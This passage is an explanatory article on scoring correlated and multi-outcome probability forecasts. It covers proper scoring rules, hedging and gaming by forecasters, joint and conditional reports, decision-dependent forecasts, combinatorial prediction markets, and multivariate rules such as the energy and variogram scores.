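# How to score correlated and multi-outcome forecasts without rewarding hedging or gaming

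## Proper scoring rules and correlated outcomes: the basics

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. When a question has more than two possible answers, the forecaster gives each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Weather services, forecasting websites and experimental economists use scoring rules to find out who forecasts well and to give people a reason to report what they really think.

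Brier (1950) wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* while he was a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to check forecasts. He observed that a forecaster under a bad scoring system either ignores it or starts "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. He proposed a formula meant to remove that temptation. This is harder to do when forecasts come in linked sets, such as every state in an election or every match in a knockout tournament.

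### The Brier score and the log score

For a yes-or-no question, let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be the stated probability. The Brier score is

(p − x)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. For a question with several possible answers, the scorer sums the squared differences for each answer. For a set of questions, the scorer adds up or averages the scores.

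Brier himself summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figure above. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which version each one uses. In his example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, and it rained on three of the ten days. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another would have scored 0.42 at best, by saying 0.3 every time, and 0.44 by saying 0.2 every time.

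The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of p scores ln(p) if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. On yes-or-no questions the score is never above zero, and higher (closer to zero) is better. The penalty for a wrong forecast grows steeply as the forecast approaches 0% or 100%. The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Scores FAQ*, compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. If the event happens, the scores are almost the same, at −0.01 and −0.001. If it does not, they are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

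### Why an honest report gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but is free to report any p. The forecaster cannot know the score in advance but can work out the expected score, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own belief. For the Brier score:

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= q − 2pq + p²

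= q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term of the last line, q(1 − q), comes from uncertainty about the outcome and does not depend on the report. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q. With a belief of 0.8, the honest report has an expected score of 0.16, while a report of 0.9 has 0.17 and a report of 1 has 0.20. Reporting too low raises the expected score as much as reporting too high by the same amount.

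A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, by the algebra above. The log score is also strictly proper because its expected value, q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p < q, zero when p = q and negative when p > q.

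*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely happens and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes an outcome has probability 0.8 expects to score 0.8 by reporting 0.8, but also by reporting 0.51 or 0.99. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one, so the rule is proper, but it isn't strictly proper because other reports do equally well.

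Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the distance between the report and the forecaster's belief, so a report 0.05 away from the belief worsens the expected score by only 0.0025. A strictly proper rule gives the honest report the best expected score, but a modest outside incentive can outweigh the small penalty for reporting something close to it.

The theory developed from Brier's formula. I. J. Good introduced the log score in a 1952 paper, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave the subject much of its present shape in 1971. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, reprints long extracts from Savage's paper, including the passage that credits Brier with the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules. Savage, following a 1956 result of John McCarthy, described how to build proper rules for any finite set of outcomes. For a yes-or-no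 question, a rule can be built from an arch over the interval from 0 to 1 and the line that touches it at the reported probability p. The height of that line at 1 is the loss if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the loss if it does not. A forecaster who believes q then expects a loss equal to the height of the line at q. Because the arch lies underneath every line that touches it, the line that touches it at q has the lowest height there, so the forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting q. The arch q(1 − q) produces the Brier score, and other arches produce infinitely many other proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery's paper, published in a journal in 2007, extended the result to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity.

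All these rules reward honest forecasts, but they can rank forecasters differently. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second forecaster gets the better log score (−0.60 against −0.69) because they gave Brazil a higher probability of winning. The first gets the better Brier score, summed over the three results (0.38 against 0.405, where lower is better), because the second put so much probability on a draw. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so whoever runs the scoring has to decide which kind of error matters more.

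### A rule that pays the stated probability

The most natural rule of all is not proper. It pays the forecaster the probability they gave to what happened: 0.8 points for a forecast of 80% if the event occurs, 0.2 if it does not. With belief q and report p, the expected payment is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

The expected score is a straight line in the reported probability p. If the forecaster's belief q is above one half, the line rises with p and the best report is 1; if q is below one half, the best report is 0. With a belief of 0.8, the honest report scores 0.68 on average and a report of 1 scores 0.80.

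| Report, when the belief is 0.8 | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected payment under the linear rule (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.20 | minus infinity | 0.80 |

Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and note that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal. The average absolute gap between forecast and outcome resembles the Brier score, but it is improper too. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* shows that a forecaster whose belief is anything other than one half minimises the expected gap by reporting 0 or 1. In an example from Metaculus, the chance of rolling a six on a die is about 17%. A forecaster who reports 17% scores 0.72 on average under the linear score, but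 the same forecaster could score 0.80 by reporting 5%.

### Outcomes that share a cause

Two events are correlated when learning that one has happened changes the probability of the other. Often neither event affects the other, and something else moves both: a shared cause. Take two flights leaving the same airport on a winter morning. Suppose there is a 20% chance of heavy snow, that each flight has a 90% chance of delay if it snows, and that each has a 10% chance if it does not. Each flight's overall chance of delay is then

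0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If the two delays were independent, both flights would be late with probability 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7%. The true probability is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 17%. A traveller who hears that the first flight is late should raise the probability that the second is late from 26% to about 65%. The two separate forecasts of 26% don't show this correlation. Showing it requires a joint forecast, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes.

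Election outcomes are also correlated. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) modelled voter preferences across the American states in the 2024 presidential race and found that two common factors explained the vast majority of the variation. A forecaster who treats the states as independent can badly misjudge a candidate's chance of winning the election, even with a sound probability for every state.

The Brier score and the log score remain proper when outcomes are correlated. Gneiting and Raftery observe that a sum of proper scores is itself proper, and this holds for linked questions because the expected total is the sum of the expected scores whether or not the outcomes are independent. Forecasters therefore still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe on each question. But correlation can change the spread of the total, making an overconfident forecaster far more likely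 to get an excellent score by luck. Suppose thirty questions all depend on one event, and a forecaster believes 0.5 on each. Reporting 0.5 throughout guarantees an average Brier score of 0.25, while reporting 1 throughout gives an expected average of 0.5, which is twice as bad. If the thirty outcomes always match, though, reporting 1 throughout has an even chance of a perfect score. With thirty independent questions, that chance would be about one in a billion.

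### Hedging, exaggeration and honest uncertainty

Meteorologists use "hedging" for any report that differs from the forecaster's belief, and Jolliffe and Stephenson define it that way. A narrower sense is more useful, because people depart from their beliefs in two opposite directions for different reasons. Hedging, in the narrow sense, means shading or spreading one's reports to cover several outcomes. MacKay describes doing this when he was leading his department's football prediction contest with a few games to go. He submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, so that he could not lose. Exaggeration, which the forecasting literature calls "extremizing", means reporting probabilities nearer 0 or 1 than one believes. MacKay expects it from the people in second and third place, who might believe 55% and submit 100% in the hope of overtaking the leader.

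Gaming is the broader term and covers any forecast that someone reports for its effect on their score, rank or prize rather than because they believe it. Copying the crowd's forecast can be gaming, and Metaculus hides that forecast at the start of many tournament questions because people could otherwise get decent scores by repeating it. But a forecaster who copies the crowd because they trust it more than themselves is reporting an honest belief.

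Honest uncertainty can look exactly like hedging. Shortly before the 2024 election, with seven battleground states polling within a point or two, Nate Silver, the founder of the polling site FiveThirtyEight, wrote that "50-50 is the only responsible forecast". Someone who put 0.5 on each of the seven states, or on thirty questions that depended on the result, may have believed every number. A scorer cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the forecaster was hedging or was uncertain.

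Donald Trump won all seven swing states in 2024. A forecaster who gave him a 0.9 probability in each had a Brier score of 0.01 per state, against 0.25 for one who gave him 0.5. Most of that gap reflects a single national swing that the scoring counted seven times, so it is weak evidence that the first forecaster knew more and no evidence that the second was hedging.

Honest forecasts can still be inaccurate. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with how often rain fell at each stated probability, and concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust the scale. That forecaster may well have believed every figure. A proper rule gives people a reason to report their beliefs and to improve them, though improving them takes longer.

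### Three places where honesty can fail

A scoring rule may itself be improper, as the linear score is, or a proper rule may become improper through an adjustment that seems harmless. The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline by dividing one Brier score by another. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that when the baseline is the event's frequency in the sample being scored, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. Gneiting and Raftery add that the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. Thirty questions that share a cause are not thirty independent forecasts, so a large number of questions is less reassuring when their outcomes are correlated.

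A prize or ranking can give forecasters a reason to misreport even under a proper scoring rule. The algebra above assumes that the forecaster wants only the best expected score. MacKay advises an employer who pays a weather forecaster by Brier score to make the bonus proportional to the score, since a bonus that starts at some threshold gives the forecaster a reason to gamble or to play safe. Savage warned that even without a contest, large stakes lead experts to report numbers that partly reflect their attitude to money, and that professionals also have an incentive "to appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy" of keeping their jobs. He hoped that small or purely symbolic payments would help.

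The third place is training, where a score can reward false probabilities without anyone trying to game it. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way to fit a probability model, which is to choose the settings that give the best average score on past data. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood, a widely used method in statistics. If the score is strictly proper, then with enough data the best settings reproduce the true probabilities. With the linear score, the same procedure favours a model that gives every event a probability of 0 or 1.

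## Deciding what forecasters report: separate, conditional or joint probabilities

Before choosing a rule, anyone scoring a set of linked questions has to decide what forecasters should submit. One probability per question is the easiest report to write and to score. Reports that also include the links between questions take more effort or computing, or add noise.

### Adding up separate forecasts

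Suppose a forecaster reports p₁, …, pₙ on n questions, and the scorer applies a proper rule S to each answer and adds the results. Writing x₁, …, xₙ for the outcomes and E for the forecaster's expectation:

E[S(p₁, x₁) + … + S(pₙ, xₙ)]

= E[S(p₁, x₁)] + … + E[S(pₙ, xₙ)]

Expectations add even when the outcomes are linked. Each term in the second line depends only on the report and the belief for one question, so the honest report is best in every term. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) state more generally, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, that the total stays proper if the scorer uses a different proper rule for each question and any nonnegative weights.

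The two winter flights each have a 26% chance of delay, so an honest forecaster expects a total Brier score of 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.385. The expected score is the same whether one snowstorm delays both flights or their delays are independent.

### Two events that always happen together

Suppose a parliament is about to vote on a bill that contains both a tax cut and a pension rise. The bill has a 50% chance of passing. Anna knows the measures are in the same bill. Ben thinks they are in separate bills and that the two votes are independent. Each reports 0.5 for the tax cut and 0.5 for the pension rise.

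Their summed Brier scores are both 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, whatever parliament does, and their summed log scores are both −1.39. No rule could separate them, because they have submitted the same two numbers. Their joint forecasts are very different:

| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only the tax cut passes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only the pension rise passes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither passes | 0.5 | 0.25 |

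If each forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the combination that happened, Anna gets ln 0.5 = −0.69 and Ben gets ln 0.25 = −1.39. A finance minister who has to pay for both measures would care about the difference. With ten measures in the bill, Anna would still put the chance of paying for all of them at one in two, while Ben would put it at one in 1,024.

Separate probabilities for each state or match are enough unless someone also needs a total, a winner or the chance that several things go wrong at once.

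### Listing every combination

The most complete report gives a probability for every combination of outcomes. For n yes-or-no questions there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 128 for seven battleground states and more than a billion for thirty questions. The American college basketball tournament has 64 teams and 63 games (Chen, Goel and Pennock, 2008, *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments*), so it can unfold in 2⁶³ ways, or about 9.2 quintillion.

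Nobody can write that list, but a forecaster with a statistical model could submit a program that returns the probability of any combination on request. The log score suits this arrangement because the scorer needs only the probability of the combination that occurred. But the scorer also has to know that the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 1. A program that returned 0.9 for every combination would get an excellent score, and the scorer couldn't detect the problem by adding up the probabilities because there are 9.2 quintillion of them.

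A less demanding option is to have forecasters report on pairs of events. Thirty questions make 435 pairs, and for each pair the forecaster adds one number, the chance that both events happen. Pic and colleagues describe scoring every pair with a proper rule for two outcomes and adding the results, with heavier weights on pairs that probably have a strong link, such as neighbouring weather stations. This would distinguish Anna from Ben, but it can still miss links among three or more events. If two fair coins decide A and B, and C happens exactly when both or neither of A and B happen, then every pair is independent even though any two of the events determine the third.

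### Sample scenarios

Forecasters who run simulations can submit the results directly, such as 1,000 complete versions of an election night or a tournament. Weather forecasters often work this way and call the set of scenarios an ensemble. If the first flight is late in 260 of 1,000 scenarios, the forecast is 26%. Counting scenarios also gives the chance that both flights are late, or that a candidate wins at least five of seven states.

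Reporting a joint forecast as simulated scenarios adds sampling noise. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and draws M scenarios at random, the noise adds q(1 − q)/M to the expected Brier score on that question. For a belief of 0.5 and 100 scenarios this is 0.0025, which hardly matters. But a thousand simulated tournaments will almost certainly not include the real one, so the log score of the joint forecast would be minus infinity. Scorers therefore reduce each scenario to something simpler, such as the number of states won, and apply a proper rule to that. Pic and colleagues prove that the result is still proper. Scorers can also use rules such as the energy score, which measure how far the scenarios lie from the outcome.

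Forecasters who report scenarios need enough of them to express their probabilities. An ordinary tournament bracket is a single scenario, so someone who thinks a team has an 80% chance of winning a game can only pick that team or its opponent.

### A chain of conditional probabilities

Any joint probability can be broken into steps. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

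The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log scores of the steps add up to the log score of the joint forecast. Suppose the first of two flights has a 0.26 chance of being late and, if it is, the second has a 0.654 chance of being late. If both are late, the two log scores are −1.347 and −0.425, which add up to −1.772, the log score for the joint probability of 17% (ln 0.17). The expected score over all possible outcomes is −1.01 for a forecaster who knows about the link between the flights and −1.15 for one who treats them as independent.

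A chain of conditional probabilities also prevents a dishonest program from reporting joint probabilities that don't add up to 1. As long as every step is a valid probability, the implied probabilities of all the combinations add up to 1.

The Brier score doesn't have this additive property. Suppose the first flight is late and the second is on time. Scoring the first flight, then the second conditional on the first, gives Brier scores of 0.55 and 0.43, which add up to 0.98. Starting with the second flight gives 0.07 and 0.77, which add up to 0.84, for the same joint forecast. The log score is ln 0.09 in either order. Brier scores on the steps are still proper, but the order affects the total, so the scorer has to fix it in advance.

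A full chain of conditional probabilities for n questions needs only one number fewer than the list of combinations. A Bayesian network needs fewer because it leaves out links that don't exist. It is a diagram in which each question depends directly on only a few others. If thirty questions are linked only through who wins an election, the forecaster needs one probability for the election and two for each question, 61 in all. If the diagram is wrong, the joint forecast is wrong even if each number in it is reasonable.

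Forecasters can also forecast one question at a time, waiting for each to resolve before giving the next probability. This requires only n probabilities, and the log scores still add up in the same way. But news arrives between questions, so the total no longer measures what the forecaster knew at the start.

### Scoring a conditional question

A conditional question asks how likely an event is if another event happens. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format that pairs two such questions. In one example, forecasters estimate the chance that Alphabet's market value will fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reaches a 5% market share, and the chance that it will if Bing does not. The community forecasts were 56% and 44%, respectively. Only the forecast whose condition is met gets scored. If Bing falls short of 5% and Alphabet's value falls below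 $1 trillion, the 44% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.31 and the 56% forecast gets no score.

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti used the same idea for the Brier score, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) explain in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*. Let H be 1 if the condition occurs and 0 if it doesn't, let x be the outcome and let r be the report. The penalty is

H(x − r)²

If the forecaster believes that the condition has probability P(H) and that the event has probability q given the condition, the expected penalty is

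P(H) × [q(1 − q) + (r − q)²]

The forecaster can't change P(H), so the best report is r = q. The same argument works for any proper rule.

Multiplying by P(H) weakens the incentive to report honestly. If the condition has a 1% chance, a report 0.05 away from the forecaster's belief adds 0.000025 to the expected Brier score, a hundredth of what it would add on an unconditional question. The scorer will also discard about 99% of answers to such questions. If the condition is impossible, any report does equally well.

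A forecaster can give a full joint forecast of two events with three probabilities, one for the first event and one for the second event under each outcome of the first. Anna would say 0.5 for the tax cut, then 1 for the pension rise if the tax cut passes and 0 if it fails. Ben would say 0.5 all three times. Adding the log score for the tax cut to the log score for the conditional forecast whose condition was met gives −0.69 for Anna and −1.39 for Ben, the same as their scores on the full list of joint outcomes.

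### When the forecast decides the condition

The proof assumes that the forecaster can't influence whether the condition is met. Forecasters often can, because people ask conditional questions to choose between options. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works through a case that fits a company choosing between two advertising campaigns. Campaign A has a 50% chance of success and campaign B has 25%. The company will run whichever campaign the forecaster rates higher, and only the forecast for that campaign is scored.

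An honest forecaster reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, the company runs A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A, the company runs B and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false report on A is never scored because the company doesn't run A, and the forecast for B is accurate. The forecaster gets a better score because B's outcome is easier to predict, but the company runs the worse campaign.

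Random choice can fix this. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes rules that give every option some chance, with most of the weight on the one that looks best. The scorer then divides each score by the probability with which the company chose that option. This division cancels the chance of being chosen, so a forecaster's expected score is the sum of the expected scores on both campaigns. If the company runs the favourite 90% of the time, the honest forecaster now expects 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, and the one who says 0.2 for A expects 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53. The drawback is that the company runs the less promising campaign one time in ten, and the scorer then multiplies the score by ten, which makes the results noisier.

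Another fix in the paper by Boeken and colleagues is to pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen option turns out, plus a proper score too small to outweigh the difference between the options. This works only if the company knows roughly how big that difference is.

### A conditional probability is not a causal effect

An honest, accurate conditional forecast can still mislead someone who uses it to make a decision. The second flight has a 65% chance of delay if the first is late and a 12% chance if the first is on time. If the airline deliberately held the first flight, the second's chance of delay would still be 26%, because the link between the delays comes from the snow.

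Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example. If the Democrats win the 2026 election, the economy may be more likely to do badly in 2027, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped them win and then continued. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, points out that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but randomised trials suggest taking vitamin D has at most a small effect. People with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke.

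One remedy is to add the shared causes to the condition. If it snows, the second flight has a 90% chance of delay whether or not the first is late, so the first delay no longer appears to affect the second. Alexander notes that ten such variables make 2¹⁰ branches, which is far too many for human forecasters but feasible for AI ones, though the AI forecasters' record on conditional questions has been weaker. The method works only if the list of shared causes is complete.

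"Futarchy" is the economist Robin Hanson's name for government by conditional markets, in which people bet on the results of each policy and the organiser refunds bets on policies that aren't adopted. Dynomight argues that the prices don't necessarily measure a policy's causal effect, even when they decide which policy is adopted. Suppose a trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and thinks there is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organiser takes bets on heads for each coin, flips whichever coin has the higher price, and refunds bets on the other. The trader should pay more for B, because if B always lands heads, other traders may find out and push up its price, and if it always lands tails, the trader will probably get a refund.

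Hanson replied that a decision-maker should want the same price that makes money for traders. A commenter objected more narrowly that the distortion matters mainly for options unlikely to win, because a trader whose own bid might cause the coin to be flipped can't count on a refund. If that is right, the market might still pick the best option even though the losers' prices are unreliable. Neither reply shows that prices equal causal effects in general. They do if bets count only when a lottery decides whether the condition occurs, because then nothing else can influence both the condition and the outcome.

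### A market that holds one joint forecast

In the formats above, each forecaster works alone. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, designed a market in which many people edit a single joint forecast. Anyone can change the current probabilities. A trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ receives

b × ln(p′/p)

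where b is a number that the sponsor chooses to set the size of the stakes. This is the trader's own log score minus the previous trader's, multiplied by b. Nobody can alter the previous trader's score, so a trader does best, in expectation, by moving the market to what they believe. The guarantee covers traders who care about average winnings and think only about the current trade. One who plans to come back later might gain by misleading the others first.

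Suppose the market on the tax cut and the pension rise starts at 0.25 for each combination. Anna changes "both" and "neither" to 0.49 each and the other two to 0.01 each. Another trader then hears that the bill has more support and moves "both" to 0.7. If the bill passes, Anna receives b × ln(0.49/0.25) = 0.67b and the other trader receives b × ln(0.7/0.49) = 0.36b. The sponsor pays 1.03b in total. This amount depends only on the starting and final probabilities of "both", however many people trade in between.

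If the market starts with equal probabilities, the sponsor can lose at most b times the logarithm of the number of combinations. That is 1.39b for the two measures, the same as for two separate markets, and 43.7b for the whole basketball tournament, or about $4,400 if b is $100. Hanson shows that, with the same b, a sponsor can open betting on every combination for no more than the cost of markets on the basic questions alone. He also shows that the logarithmic rule is the only one under which a bet on one event given another does not change the probability of the condition. For example, a bet on rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday does not move the forecast for Monday.

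The prices are hard to compute. Chen, Goel and Pennock prove that pricing arbitrary bets on a tournament is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known method that stays fast as the formula grows. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, find similar difficulty even when traders can place only a few kinds of bet. Chen, Goel and Pennock also find a useful set of bets that can be priced quickly, including "this team wins this game" and "this team beats that one if they meet". They use a Bayesian network that runs backwards, from the final to the first round. As a side effect, bets on later games can make the results of first-round games depend on one another. Xia and Pennock (2011), in *An Efficient Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Pricing Combinatorial Prediction Markets for Tournaments*, approximate the prices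 by random sampling and show that the method could cover many of the bets in Yahoo's game Predictalot.

*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes WiseQ, a play-money market that ran for seven weeks before the 2012 election. To keep the market fast, they priced groups of bets separately and corrected some of the contradictions between them afterwards. Its 437 active traders made 3,137 trades in 514 different bets. Of those bets, 261 had only one buyer, and a market that had to match buyers with sellers would not have worked for bets like these.

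WiseQ's prices carried information that separate forecasts lack. On the morning after the first debate, they implied that Barack Obama had more than a 90% chance of winning the presidency if he won Ohio, but that Mitt Romney had only a 41% chance if he won it. WiseQ also had a better average log score on pairs of states than PredictWise, a leading forecast of individual states, and its lead was larger on pairs than on single states. The researchers converted PredictWise's probabilities into forecasts for pairs in two ways. One assumed that the states were independent. The other, which was consistently more accurate, ranked the states by a candidate's chances and assumed that the candidate would win a state only after winning every state ranked above it. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the 1,275 pairs came from one election night with one national result, and the designers'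 starting prices could already link states before anyone traded.

| Report | Numbers for 30 yes-or-no questions | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probabilities | 30 | Leaves out every link | Probabilities for individual questions |
| Separate probabilities and all pairs | 465 | Leaves out links among three or more events | Checking whether forecasters understand a shared cause |
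| Every combination | About 1.07 billion | Impossible to write by hand beyond a few questions | Small sets, or forecasters with a model that the scorer can check |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | 61 if one extra event drives them all; about 1.07 billion if everything is linked | A wrong diagram spoils the joint forecast | Sets with a known shared cause |
| Conditional pair | 2 for each pair | Half the answers go unscored; no causal reading | What to expect if a particular event happens |
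| Sample scenarios | 30 answers in each scenario | Sampling noise; no usable log score on large combinations | Totals, winners and other summaries from simulations |
| Market on a joint forecast | Traders change only what they want to | Computing, a subsidy and thin trading | One shared forecast from many people |

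## Choosing a rule for a joint forecast

A scorer who collects joint forecasts needs a rule that compares the whole forecast with the whole outcome. Several strictly proper rules do this. Some need a probability for every combination of outcomes, while others need only sample scenarios. Some lose sensitivity when there are many questions.

Anna and Ben's forecasts for the tax cut and the pension rise make a useful test. Anna gives 0.5 to "both pass" and 0.5 to "neither passes", while Ben gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations. Carla, a new forecaster, is certain that both will pass.

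### Scoring the full list of combinations

The joint log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the combination that occurred. Anna scores −0.693 and Ben scores −1.386. The score is strictly proper because the four combinations are four possible answers to one question. The gap grows with the number of measures in the bill. With thirty measures, Anna would still score −0.693 and Ben would score −20.8.

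The rule's weakness is how it treats a probability of zero. If parliament splits the bill and passes only the tax cut, Anna scores minus infinity because she gave that combination no chance. Had she given 0.49 to each of the two likely combinations and 0.01 to each of the others, she would have scored −0.71 if both passed and −4.6 after the split. She would have avoided the infinite penalty in exchange for a slightly lower score in the likely cases.

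A minimum probability like the 0.1% that Metaculus imposes on single questions doesn't work for every combination of results in a long list of questions. For seven battleground states, the minimums would add up to 12.8% of the total probability, and for thirty questions they would add up to far more than 100%. The scorer can instead set a minimum for each step in a chain of conditional probabilities. Using a chain also excludes programs whose probabilities add up to more than 1.

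The joint Brier score adds up the squared errors over the whole list. If p is the probability of the combination that occurred, the score is

(1 − p)² + the sum of the squares of all the other probabilities

When both measures pass, Anna scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and Ben scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The rule is strictly proper, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs scores at most 2 points.

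The joint Brier score works badly for large sets of questions. Suppose ten questions are independent, and a skilled forecaster is correctly 80% confident in one answer to each, while a guesser says 50% every time. If the scorer adds up separate Brier scores, the skilled forecaster expects 1.6 and the guesser 2.5. Their expected joint Brier scores are 0.979 and 0.999. With thirty questions, both joint scores are 1.0000 to four decimal places. Any particular combination of thirty answers is improbable, and the rule treats a combination with 29 right answers as no better than one with none.

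### Measuring distance: the energy score

The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced, gives credit for near misses. Let x be the outcome, written as a list of numbers, and let X and X′ be two scenarios drawn independently from the forecast. The score is

E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

where E is the average over draws and the bars mean straight-line distance. Lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, the distance between two scenarios is the square root of the number of questions they answer differently.

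If both measures pass, half of Anna's scenarios match the outcome and the other half differ on both measures, a distance of 1.414, so the average distance is 0.707. Two scenarios from her forecast are also 0.707 apart on average. Her score is the first average minus half the second, or 0.707 − 0.354 = 0.354. For Ben both averages are 0.854, so his score is 0.427. Carla scores 0 if the bill passes and 1.414 if it fails.

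The second term gives credit for honest spread. Without it, forecasters would do best to put all their probability on one central scenario, much as the linear score pushes them to 0 or 1. With it, a forecaster who reports F but believes G expects to lose

E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

compared with an honest report, where X and X′ come from F and Y and Y′ come from G. Scenarios from two different forecasts lie further apart than scenarios from the same forecast do on average, so the loss is positive unless F and G are identical. The energy score is therefore strictly proper.

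*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) groups the Brier and energy scores into one family, whose members differ only in how they measure the distance between scenarios. If every two different scenarios were a distance of 1 apart, the score would be half the joint Brier score. If the distance were the number of different answers, the score would be the sum of the separate Brier scores, and Anna and Ben would tie. The energy score uses the square root of that number, which lies between these two distances. On a single yes-or-no question, it equals the Brier score.

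A rule that needs only scenarios has a large advantage when questions ask for numbers such as vote shares. A log score would then need a smooth density estimated from the scenarios. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that such estimates can be fragile. If the outcome falls in the tail of the forecast, the score may depend heavily on how much smoothing the scorer chose.

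### Scoring pairs: the variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed a rule aimed at the links themselves. For each pair of questions i and j, it compares the actual gap between the two outcomes with the gap that the forecast implies:

(|xᵢ − xⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The scorer adds this up over all pairs, with weights if some pairs matter more. The power p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2, and a lower power reduces the influence of large gaps. The published formula counts each pair twice, which only doubles the total.

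On yes-or-no questions the gap is always 0 or 1, so the power makes no difference. The variogram score for a pair is then the Brier score on the question "will these two come out differently?" Anna gives that a 0% chance and scores 0, while Ben gives it 50% and scores 0.25.

Carla also scores 0, whether the bill passes or fails, because in her forecast the two measures always pass or fail together. Someone certain that both will fail would too. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, and a forecaster scored on it alone has no reason to find out how likely the bill is to pass. The same problem affects numerical forecasts. If someone predicts a candidate's vote share five points too high in every state, the predicted gaps between states don't change, and neither does the variogram score.

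The remedy is to add a Brier score for the separate probability of each measure. Anna then totals 0.5, Ben 0.75, and Carla either 0 or 2, for an average of 1. For two yes-or-no questions, this total is strictly proper. The Brier scores reward the right p₁ and p₂, the variogram score rewards the right chance d that the answers differ, and these three numbers determine the chance that both events happen, (p₁ + p₂ − d)/2. The total also equals the joint Brier score. With three or more questions, the two scores differ. The sum of Brier and variogram scores stays sensitive as the set grows, but it can't detect links that appear only among three or more events.

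The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses the forecast's averages μ and its covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each quantity varies and how each pair varies together:

ln(det Σ) + (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

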